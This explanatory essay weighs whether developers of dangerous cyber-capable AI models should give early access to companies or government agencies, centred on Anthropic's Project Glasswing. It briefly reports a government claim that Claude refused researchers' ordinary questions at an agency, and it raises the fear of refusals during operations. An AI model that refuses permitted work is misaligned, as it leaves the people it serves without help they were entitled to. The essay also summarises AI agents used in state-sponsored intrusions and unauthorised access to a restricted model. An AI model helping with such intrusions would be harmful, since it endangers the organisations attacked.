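# Should AI developers trust companies over government agencies with dangerous capabilities?

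## Who received early access to a dangerous model in 2026

Developers, the companies that train AI models, control who may use those models. They put most new models on general sale, but may hold one back because it has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause large-scale harm if misused. The developer can still give chosen organisations early access, which means use of the model, or of a version with fewer safeguards, before a public release or instead of one. The gatekeeper is whoever decides which applicants receive early access.

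In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits flaws in software. Nearly all the recipients it named were large companies. The main civilian cyber defence agency of the United States received a briefing but no access.

### Why developers restrict models that find flaws

Some software flaws let an outsider crash a machine, read private data or take control. Maintainers fix such a flaw with a patch, which is corrected code that users install. A zero-day is a flaw the maintainers don't know about, so no patch exists. An attacker who finds one can use it against any exposed machine that runs the software.

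Attackers and defenders both read code or probe a running program until something misbehaves, and both may then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw, to confirm that it is real. The defender then reports the flaw and waits for a patch, while the attacker uses the exploit on systems that have not yet been patched. A model that speeds up finding and confirming flaws helps both, but the defender still has to get the flaw patched, which is slower. Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks said in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that patching industrial equipment, such as the devices that run a cargo ship or a cell tower, is harder than running a software update.

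According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video tool FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into complete control of the machine.

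Those are a developer's claims about its own product, but the British government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden string. No model could complete tasks of that level before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks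 once it had a way in.

Criminals and spies had already shown interest in weaker models. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had sent AI agents into roughly 30 targets, and that the agents handled most of the operation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread to less careful actors. If so, restricting access gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have an equivalent tool. The company said it had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to offer models of the same class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

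### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the restricted programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. It said it chose them because they "build or maintain critical software infrastructure". They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse.

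Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which it said would cover substantial use during the research preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share what they learned with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also gave $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to the projects Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic made the donations in response to a practical problem, since maintainers have to check and fix the thousands of flaws such a model can report.

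The recipients included a non-profit, the Linux Foundation. It is a public-interest defender, meaning a body that protects people who are not its paying customers. Civilian cyber agencies, public hospitals, small utilities, open-source maintainers and non-profit security teams also fit this definition. Individual open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme. Other kinds of defender are harder to find on the list. Axios noted a week after the launch that firms specialising in the security of critical infrastructure, such as water and energy systems, did not appear to have a strong presence.

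Anthropic chose who received access. It did not explain in the announcement how it compared candidates or whom it turned down. The government had left it wide discretion. Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the Trump administration's approach until then as letting AI companies decide what safeguards to adopt. Anthropic suggested that in the medium term an independent body with private and public members might be ideal for running this kind of work.

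### What government bodies had in April 2026

A government body could be briefed on the model's capabilities, test the model to measure the danger for itself, or have working access, which let an organisation use the model on the systems it wanted to protect. The Glasswing partners had working access. Press accounts from that month sometimes confuse these three arrangements, and much of what they report comes from unnamed sources.

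The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian federal agencies and infrastructure operators, from banks to power plants, defend themselves. Security teams look to it for threat intelligence and advice on what to fix first. Anthropic briefed CISA, but Axios reported on 21 April, citing two sources, that the agency could not use the model (*Scoop*, 2026). Defense One (2026) reported that CISA got access only in June.

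The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models under agreements with developers, in some cases before release. After CAISI signed its latest round of agreements, AEI, a Washington think tank, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft among those developers. Anthropic also briefed CAISI, and Axios reported that CAISI was testing Mythos Preview.

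The National Security Agency (NSA), which defends national security systems and also gathers foreign intelligence by hacking, apparently had working access to the model. Two sources in Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA said the agency was using it, and one of them said the NSA was among the unnamed recipients. It was unclear how the NSA was using the model. Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

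Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had the model for testing, and Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through the institute. The institute has measured the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defence.

The Treasury was also negotiating for access, and when agencies asked whether they could use the model at all, the White House budget office said it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. In April 2026, an intelligence agency and two testing bodies had the model in some form, but CISA, whose job is to help everyone else defend themselves, did not. Access therefore did not divide neatly between companies and government.

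### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The NSA belongs to the Department of Defense, which was in court with Anthropic at the time after a dispute over contract terms. In July 2025, the department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. In later negotiations, it demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, it argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are too unreliable for such weapons. Axios reported that the Pentagon considered the exceptions vaguely defined and unduly restrictive.

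On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an ultimatum that expired at the end of the week. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts on security grounds. Anthropic wrote that the government had never publicly applied the label to an American company before.

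The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) shows how the cases diverged. In California, a federal judge suspended the president's order and the designation under the first statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) on 26 March. On 27 August the same judge permanently struck down that designation, ruling that it violated the company's constitutional rights and administrative law. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the finding of "unlawful retaliation".

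On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one under a 2018 law on federal supply chains (41 U.S.C. § 4713). *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the two rulings differ largely because the statutes have different requirements. The California judge read the first statute as requiring the supplier to have a bad motive and found none. The appeals panel did not dispute that finding, but it read the 2018 law as requiring only a reasonable judgement that the supplier poses a risk, whatever its intentions. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the panel accepted that the department could reasonably fear that a refusal during active operations could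 lead to deaths. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under both laws.

The department may therefore keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case.

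When Glasswing launched on 7 April, the California injunction was in force and the second designation stood, so Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts but free to do business with the rest of the government. The designation did not stop Anthropic from giving the model to CISA, a civilian agency, or keep it from the NSA, which is part of the department that made the designation. The dispute may still have slowed agencies' access. Axios described the subject as a "hot potato" for Trump officials, and the budget office's holding reply suggests that agencies were unsure what they were allowed to do.

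### Whether Anthropic preferred companies

Anthropic did not say that it trusts companies more than agencies, either in its launch announcement or in its officials' remarks to reporters that month, though its list of partners could be read that way. In the announcement, it gives governments an "essential role" in assessing and reducing national security risks from AI, and offers help to local, state and federal representatives. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) quotes a company official as saying that bringing government in early "was a priority from the start". The phrases that suggest greater trust in companies come from journalists, such as "trusted industry giants" in ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* and "hand-picked" in Axios.

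A preference for companies is an inference from who had the model, and that pattern could have other causes. A rule that favours organisations which build or maintain critical software will mostly select companies, because companies write most of that software. CISA's position may also have mattered. It had lost more than a third of its staff, though Axios could not establish whether turmoil inside the agency had kept it from moving faster to secure access. Another possible explanation is favouritism. ITPro pointed out that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Apple, all Glasswing partners, had supported Anthropic's legal action against the designation. But these four companies would be near the top of almost anyone's list of firms whose software needs checking.

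The reported inclusion of the NSA complicates all of these explanations. An intelligence agency does not obviously meet the criterion of building or maintaining critical software, and a company trying to avoid government would be unlikely to start with an agency that belongs to the Pentagon. Anthropic first gave working access to organisations that could repair widely used software, reportedly included at least one intelligence agency, and only briefed the main civilian cyber-defence agency. This evidence does not establish a general distrust of the state.

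### Skill, custody and authority

Arguments about this choice often turn on the word "trust", which covers three separate questions.

One consideration in granting early access is who can use the capability well, which takes skilled staff and the power to act on what the model finds. CISA can't patch Windows as Microsoft can, but it can warn thousands of operators and help them decide which repairs to make first. No single software company is in a position to do that.

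Another question is custody, meaning how well a recipient keeps a capability, and the flaws found with it, from leaking or being misused. The flaws matter as much as the model, because an attacker could use a list of unpatched zero-days without access to Mythos. For this reason, Anthropic withheld the details of many unrepaired flaws and published only cryptographic hashes, short digital fingerprints that let it prove later what it had known. Companies and agencies pose different risks to custody. Anthropic inadvertently made a draft post about Mythos public in March. Agencies with offensive missions are known to stockpile exploits, which means deliberately leaving some flaws unrepaired. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking arm, told Defense One to expect "a real equity conversation", since a flaw that the government exploits in an adversary's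 network may also exist in American infrastructure.

The remaining question is who has the right to decide on access. Skill and good security can qualify an organisation to receive a model without giving it, or the developer that selected it, the authority to decide who else goes unprotected. A reader could accept that Microsoft and Cisco were the best first users of Mythos Preview and still object that Anthropic alone chose them. That reader might want elected governments to make the choice, and to pick the same companies.

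## The arguments for choosing companies first

Anthropic explained why it chose its Glasswing partners but did not argue that companies deserve more trust than agencies. A defender of the choice can make that argument from five premises, each supporting one or two parts of the trust a developer places in a recipient.

Trust of this kind has four parts: competence, custody, motive and accountability. Competence and custody are the skill and safekeeping described above. Motive is what the recipient wants the model for. Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. A recipient can be strong in one part and weak in another. For example, an intelligence agency may have excellent hackers and tight security but still want to leave flaws unfixed.

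| Premise | Part of trust it supports |
|---|---|
| Software owners can patch what they find | Competence |
| A small group leaks less than a large one | Custody |
| Contracts let the developer monitor a partner and cut it off | Custody, and accountability to the developer |
| Agencies may keep flaws for offensive use | Motive |
| Agencies may be understaffed or politically directed | Competence (staffing) and motive (direction) |

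### Owners can patch what they find

Microsoft can repair a flaw in Windows, while CISA would have to report it to Microsoft and wait. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more recipients in June, applies this reasoning to the whole programme. The company wrote that a successful attack on each new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

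The first weeks of the programme partly support the premise. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and the company said the slow step was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. If repair is the slow step, the model should go to those who do the repairs. Many partners were using it to write patches and check code before release. But an owner with more reports than it can handle needs help sorting them, and gains little from finding more flaws.

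A patch also protects only the machines it is installed on. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the usual delay between release and installation at weeks to months, and some old systems have no patches at all. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered flaws, so operators need to know which repairs are urgent, and CISA's job includes telling them. Some attacks don't depend on a software flaw, so a vendor can't prevent them with a patch. The attackers who shut down Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel pipeline, in 2021 got in through a remote-access account that lacked a second login check.

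The premise is a reason to choose whoever owns the code first, and the owner is not always a company. Anthropic's June group included non-profits that maintain widely used software. For a flaw in Windows, the premise is a good reason to put Microsoft ahead of CISA. It is a weaker reason to put a bank such as JPMorganChase, one of the first partners, ahead of CISA, because a bank mostly repairs its own systems.

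### A small group leaks less

Each extra recipient is another place from which the model, or a list of unpatched flaws, can leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance of a leak over some period and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 39% for 50 recipients and 87% for 200. Glasswing had roughly 50 partners in April and was growing toward about 200 after the June expansion.

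This is a good reason to be careful about adding recipients, but it applies equally to companies and agencies. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking, fifty agencies carry the same risk as fifty companies. The calculation also gives little reason to exclude any one recipient, because adding a single agency to a group of 50 raises the chance of a leak by only 0.6 percentage points.

Security standards can offset the added risk of having more recipients. If the risk is 0.25% for each recipient, 200 recipients carry about the same total risk as 50 recipients at 1% each. Anthropic required each of the new organisations to meet its security standards before getting access, which can lower the risk from each one as the group grows.

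The number of organisations with access is a crude measure of risk, because a company with thousands of engineers may expose the model to far more people than a team of ten maintainers. The risks also aren't independent if recipients share suppliers. Just Security reported that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and keeping the partner list short doesn't prevent that kind of access.

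### Contracts let the developer watch and cut off a partner

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can record what each customer asks of it, limit what the customer may do and end the arrangement. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company might limit access to its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them. Its examples are "zero data retention", under which OpenAI does not store requests or answers, and access through another company's platform.

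Such control covers the model much better than it covers the flaws partners find with it. Once a partner has found a zero-day, the description is on the partner's own machines, where the developer's logs can't track it. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos from a partner the next day, and the partner would still have its list of flaws.

Agencies can sign contracts too. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels of government* that OpenAI opened its programme to vetted federal, state and local government bodies in late April 2026. The harder problem is that a government may refuse the developer's terms, as the Pentagon did. For a military user, the developer's control over the model is a risk, since the model may refuse to answer in the middle of an operation. A civilian agency that uses a model to look for flaws faces much less risk, because a cut-off would only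 interrupt a scan.

Companies may also dislike monitoring. A partner that scans unreleased code might not want the developer to read it, particularly if the two compete. Google and Microsoft, for example, both build their own AI models. Developers also compete for customers who value privacy, which gives them a commercial reason to monitor less closely.

A contract of this kind makes the partner accountable to the developer, but outsiders still have to take the developer's word. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "a big problem" that Anthropic refused to release details and just said "trust us".

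### Agencies may keep flaws for offensive use

An agency that breaks into foreign networks loses a tool each time a vendor patches a flaw the agency was using. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. The worry that officials will keep too many flaws secret has some basis, since the NSA exploited one Windows flaw for about five years before Microsoft fixed it in 2017.

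The concern about stockpiling flaws applies to agencies that hack. CISA's mission is defensive, as is the work of a water utility or a health department. A cautious developer might still worry that CISA could pass flaws to the NSA, since both belong to the executive branch. But the NSA reportedly had Anthropic's model when CISA did not, which is the opposite of what a developer mainly afraid of stockpiling would have chosen.

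Companies can also have reasons to exploit a flaw or keep quiet about it. Some security firms write exploits for the simulated attacks they sell, and other firms sell exploits to governments. A vendor that confirms a serious flaw may face claims from customers or questions from a regulator, so its lawyers have a reason to delay disclosure or say little.

Just Security expected that schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford strong defences might move to cloud services run by the few companies with advanced access. Those companies would then gain customers because other defenders had been left out, so they would have little reason to ask Anthropic to give more defenders access.

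A vendor has a stronger incentive to repair its own product than an intelligence agency has to report a useful flaw in it, because the vendor loses business when its customers are attacked. This is some reason to trust vendors with their own code, but a much weaker reason to trust them with flaws in a competitor's code or to distrust a civilian agency.

### Agencies may be understaffed or politically directed

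An agency without enough skilled people cannot make much use of a model like Mythos, however good its motives. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that CISA had already lost staff when the administration proposed a $700 million cut to its work for 2027.

A developer can expect less from giving an understaffed organization access to a model, at least at first, but understaffing is also a reason to send help along with the model. Anthropic took that view of open-source projects, many of which depend on a handful of volunteers, when it donated money as well as access. The same reasoning would apply to an agency with too few analysts.

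Some evidence also supports the worry about political direction. The Stimson Center noted that Washington's tougher line on powerful models followed its public clash with Anthropic over military use of Claude. It warned that model reviews and export controls can be used to improve safety or to punish a company that officials consider uncooperative. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that the White House opposed giving Mythos to more civilian organisations while preparing a way for federal agencies to use it.

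These are mostly reasons to worry about a government that controls everyone else's access. They are much less relevant to whether one civilian agency should be among the recipients. A developer could refuse to let the White House choose all the recipients and still include CISA.

Political direction also gives an agency much of its accountability. Congress can question its director and change its budget, and voters can replace the administration that gives it orders. The public has no comparable power over Cisco's board. Companies face political pressure too. In June 2026, for example, an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

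### A worked example

A simple formula shows how competence and custody trade off. All its figures are illustrative.

Value of admission = (share of harm averted × 100) − (chance of leak or misuse × 500)

The 100 stands for all the harm attackers would do if no defender had the model, and the 500 for the harm from a leak, assuming a leak would be five times as bad.

| Recipient | Share of harm averted | Chance of leak or misuse | Value |
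|---|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| Coordinating agency | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| The same agency with weaker security | 0.10 | 0.03 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| The same vendor with much weaker security | 0.30 | 0.07 | 30 − 35 = −5 |

The vendor scores higher than the agency at equal risk, which illustrates the patch-owner argument numerically. But the agency also scores above zero, so a developer with room for both should admit both. Their order matters only if places are scarce, for example because the developer has few staff to support new users. A recipient breaks even when its risk equals one fifth of its share of harm averted, which means a risk of 6% for this vendor and 2% for this agency. Risk and share of harm averted determine the result, whichever sector the recipient belongs to.

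The harm from a leak will probably fall below 500 as attackers get similar models from elsewhere, because a leak then gives them less that is new. If it falls to 200, the agency with weaker security scores 10 − 6 = 4, and admitting it becomes worthwhile. A developer that keeps its list fixed for a year may therefore exclude organizations it should by then have admitted.

The benefits also depend on one another. A vendor's patch averts more harm if an agency persuades operators to install it, so part of the 0.30 credited to the vendor may be due to the agency.

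Leak risks overlap as well. If the first leak does nearly all the damage, a new recipient adds harm only when nobody else leaks. With 50 others already admitted at a 1% risk each, the chance that none of them leaks is about 61%. The expected harm from admitting the weaker agency therefore falls from 15 to about 9, and its score rises from −5 to about 1. This reasoning can justify one small addition after another while the total risk of a leak climbs towards 87%, so a developer has to assess the whole group as well as each applicant.

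### How the differential access framework would rank recipients

No developer can fill in that formula with any precision. The "differential access" framework, published in 2025, offers rougher categories. It advises developers to shape access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers, and it sets out three approaches:

- Promote access, for lower-risk capabilities: make them widely available and actively help defenders adopt them.
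- Manage access, for medium-risk capabilities: check who users are, monitor them and give more trusted groups more powerful versions.
- Deny by default, for the highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state: admit only a few defenders, under strict security.

To choose between them, the developer first rates the model's cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state), with 4 being expert level. Mythos Preview's results on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks suggest a rating of at least 4, which puts the model towards the restrictive end. Glasswing, with its selected partners and security requirements, is the kind of restrictive scheme that fits the framework.

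The developer then judges possible recipients by maturity and criticality. Maturity combines good security with the ability to put new tools to use, and criticality is how much the rest of society depends on the organisation. "Keystone defenders" score high on both, and this top rank includes both companies and government agencies. The framework's company examples include Apple, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and CrowdStrike, all of which were Glasswing partners. Its government examples include CISA, the NSA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

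Power and water utilities are typical "low-maturity critical actors". They also have high priority under the framework, but are expected to need support, often through the security firms that serve them. "Force multipliers", such as independent researchers and universities, have lower priority than both groups and would be among the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

CISA's staff losses could move it from the keystone group to the low-maturity group. It would then need a different kind of help, but it would still rank ahead of the force multipliers. Giving CISA only a briefing is hard to justify under this framework, unless its security is too poor to meet the basic requirements for any recipient.

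However, a maturity test works poorly for public-interest defenders. A small water utility needs help because it lacks money and skilled staff, and it fails the test for much the same reason. The framework has two acknowledged risks: tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and tight restriction can leave most defenders unprepared when attackers obtain similar tools. It also leaves the developer to decide who gets access, so it improves the criteria for that decision without settling who has the right to make it.

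### The case for wider access

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate over time. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that the company did not believe it should be the sole judge of who gets its tools. She wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence, not only "the Fortune 50". OpenAI planned to expand Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC), its scheme for giving verified defenders more permissive models, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

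OpenAI restricted access more tightly for its most permissive models. It first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary GPT-5.4, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also gave the model to the American and British testing bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, for evaluation. In May, OpenAI released the model's successor only in a "limited preview", according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). AFP reported the April releases by OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the same caution.

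OpenAI therefore still decided who got top-tier access. The main difference from Anthropic was that defenders could apply under general criteria, whereas Anthropic had picked its Glasswing partners itself. An open application process is fairer to a small hospital or state agency that no developer would think to invite. But applicants still depend on OpenAI's judgement, because it writes the criteria and decides who meets them.

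The two companies also made different assumptions about what attackers could use instead. OpenAI argued that existing models could already help find flaws, and that people were getting more out of them with better supporting software and more computing power. If so, keeping a model from the public denies attackers little. Anthropic assumed that attackers did not yet have anything like Mythos but soon would. In June it expected many other AI companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards.

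Both assumptions could be right about these models. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a variant of an existing model, while Mythos was the first to take over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. The companies' long-term aims were also closer than their April statements suggest. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A week later it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to an older model, according to the Stimson Center.

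In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) goes further than OpenAI. He wants developers to make frontier cyber capabilities widely available in closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He also argues that skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by older methods, so AI adds less to what they can do. He points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming attackers' operations.

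His argument depends on attackers having good alternatives to closed models. He thinks open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are only a few months behind closed ones. An attacker can strip out their safety training and run them privately, and so has little reason to use a closed model whose developer monitors its use.

The evidence on that last point is mixed. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 did use a closed model, made by Anthropic itself. Anthropic caught the campaign, which supports Saxe's faith in monitoring, but a handful of the intrusions had succeeded. Monitoring is also hard to do precisely, because a defender confirming a flaw and an attacker preparing to exploit it may make the same request. In early June Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of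 Mythos-level capabilities.

The lag between open and closed models can support either side. The Stimson Center cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that it is six to nine months. Saxe thinks a lag of months makes restriction a losing battle, while Anthropic sees those months as time for defenders to make repairs. A well-run company can install many patches in six months, so it gets some benefit from a head start. A utility whose equipment can't be patched gains little from the delay, and would gain little from access to the model without more staff and money.

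If Saxe is right, the argument for choosing companies first is much weaker, because agencies and companies could sign up for the same monitored service. But if Anthropic is right about the head start, someone has to choose the first recipients, and the case for choosing software owners is strongest in those early months.

### Whether the argument carries over to biology

AI models that help design drugs and vaccines may also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, so developers face a similar choice in biology. The argument that companies should come first because they can patch their own software is much weaker there, since a virus has no owner who can fix it and send the fix to everyone at risk. Just Security considers Glasswing unusually well suited to cyber risk because a model that finds flaws can help patch them almost as easily, and says other dangers may need other arrangements.

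Biological defence is spread across many organisations. Health agencies detect outbreaks and plan the response, laboratories develop tests, companies make vaccines and drugs, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders. The DNA suppliers are most like software vendors, because one improvement in their screening protects many people. A company-first rule would still leave out the public agencies that have to act on a warning.

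Defences also take longer to produce. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual time from finding a drug target to American approval at 10 to 15 years. Emergency vaccines can be developed much faster, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has a programme to speed them up, called the 100 Days Mission. Even so, few new medicines would be ready for use after a head start of 6 to 12 months.

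A leak could do more harm in biology, because nobody can patch a population the way they can patch software. If the illustrative harm from a leak were 2,000 instead of 500, a health agency that averted 0.10 of the harm at a 1% risk would score 10 − 20 = −10, and so would a drug company with the same two figures. The greater harm may justify requiring stricter custody from everyone, without favoring companies.

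OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research, to qualified enterprise customers in the United States on 16 April 2026. The first users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna and the Allen Institute, a non-profit research body. Customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, and to have good governance and secure, controlled access. A public laboratory could meet these conditions as well as a company could.

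Public-health bodies followed about six weeks later. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access to its life-sciences model* (Buntz, 2026) reported on 29 May that OpenAI was opening the model to selected US government and allied partners. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* names CEPI, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory among the organisations it was working with. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first developers in the programme, builds screening for DNA orders. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the model to researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organisations. In September OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind available worldwide to eligible organisations.

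A separate tier lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for biology, including preparation for outbreaks. Applicants must describe their organisation and what they plan to do, according to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. CEPI plans to tier access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a collection of data and biological AI tools, according to how far each tool or dataset could be misused. The Engine's intended users include public health officials and vaccine manufacturers.

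Other proposals focus on how to verify that a user is legitimate. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, matches access to the tool's risk level and sets out ways to verify users. NTI asks for criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) would make research institutions responsible for vetting and vouching for their own scientists. Developers would also screen the biological sequences a model produces and monitor how people use it, and institutions that supervised their users carelessly would face consequences. Under that scheme, a public-health laboratory could vouch for its staff on the same terms as a drug company.

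## Earlier cases of sharing dangerous software flaws

Long before AI models could find software flaws, the people who found them had to decide whom to tell first. Their choices give some evidence on whether it is safer and more useful to share something dangerous with companies or governments first.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Most finders and software makers follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which keeps a flaw secret until a patch is ready. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, described it to the US Senate. He was then a technical manager at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors. The usual steps are:

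1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real and judges how urgent it is.
3. The vendor writes and tests a patch. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet during this time, which is the embargo.
4. The vendor publishes the patch with a description of the flaw, and users install it.

An embargo typically lasts 90 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*. The magazine also reported in May 2026 that some specialists now think this is far too long, because models such as Mythos have made finding flaws much faster. A longer embargo makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

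The procedure works well when one finder reports to one vendor. It is much harder when many companies' products share a flaw, because somebody has to decide which companies to tell and when. Manion's order starts with whoever made the faulty component, then moves to companies that build products on it and, in rare cases, to big service providers, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams. For decades, the security industry has followed the argument that owners should be told first because they can patch, and government defenders are told last, if at all.

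Embargoes usually hold. Manion knew of no leak by the response teams of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which CERT/CC worked with closely. He knew of "a few" by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases. This is only his recollection, and some leaks may have gone unnoticed, but it helps balance the cases below, which are well known because something went wrong. Embargoes that hold get little publicity, so nobody can estimate from these few failures how often companies or agencies leak, though the cases can show how a failure happens and who it harms.

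### Spectre and Meltdown

Processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. Running them early leaves traces in a small, fast memory, and a hostile program can use those traces to work out data it shouldn't be able to read, such as passwords or encryption keys. The first flaws of this type, named Spectre and Meltdown, affected nearly all modern processors and were most dangerous on cloud servers, where different customers' programs share a machine.

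Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, told Intel about the processor flaws in June 2017. It also told the chip companies AMD and Arm. Project Zero normally gives vendors 90 days, but after consulting the companies it extended the embargo to 9 January 2018. The flaws became public on 3 January, after outside experts noticed that operating system developers were preparing patches for what looked like a processor flaw, as SecurityWeek reported.

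By then several large companies had known about the flaws for months. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* report, listed Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo among them. A person familiar with Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, said it also received early notice. DHS staff learned of the flaws from the news. The White House's top cybersecurity official wrote that the NSA had not known either.

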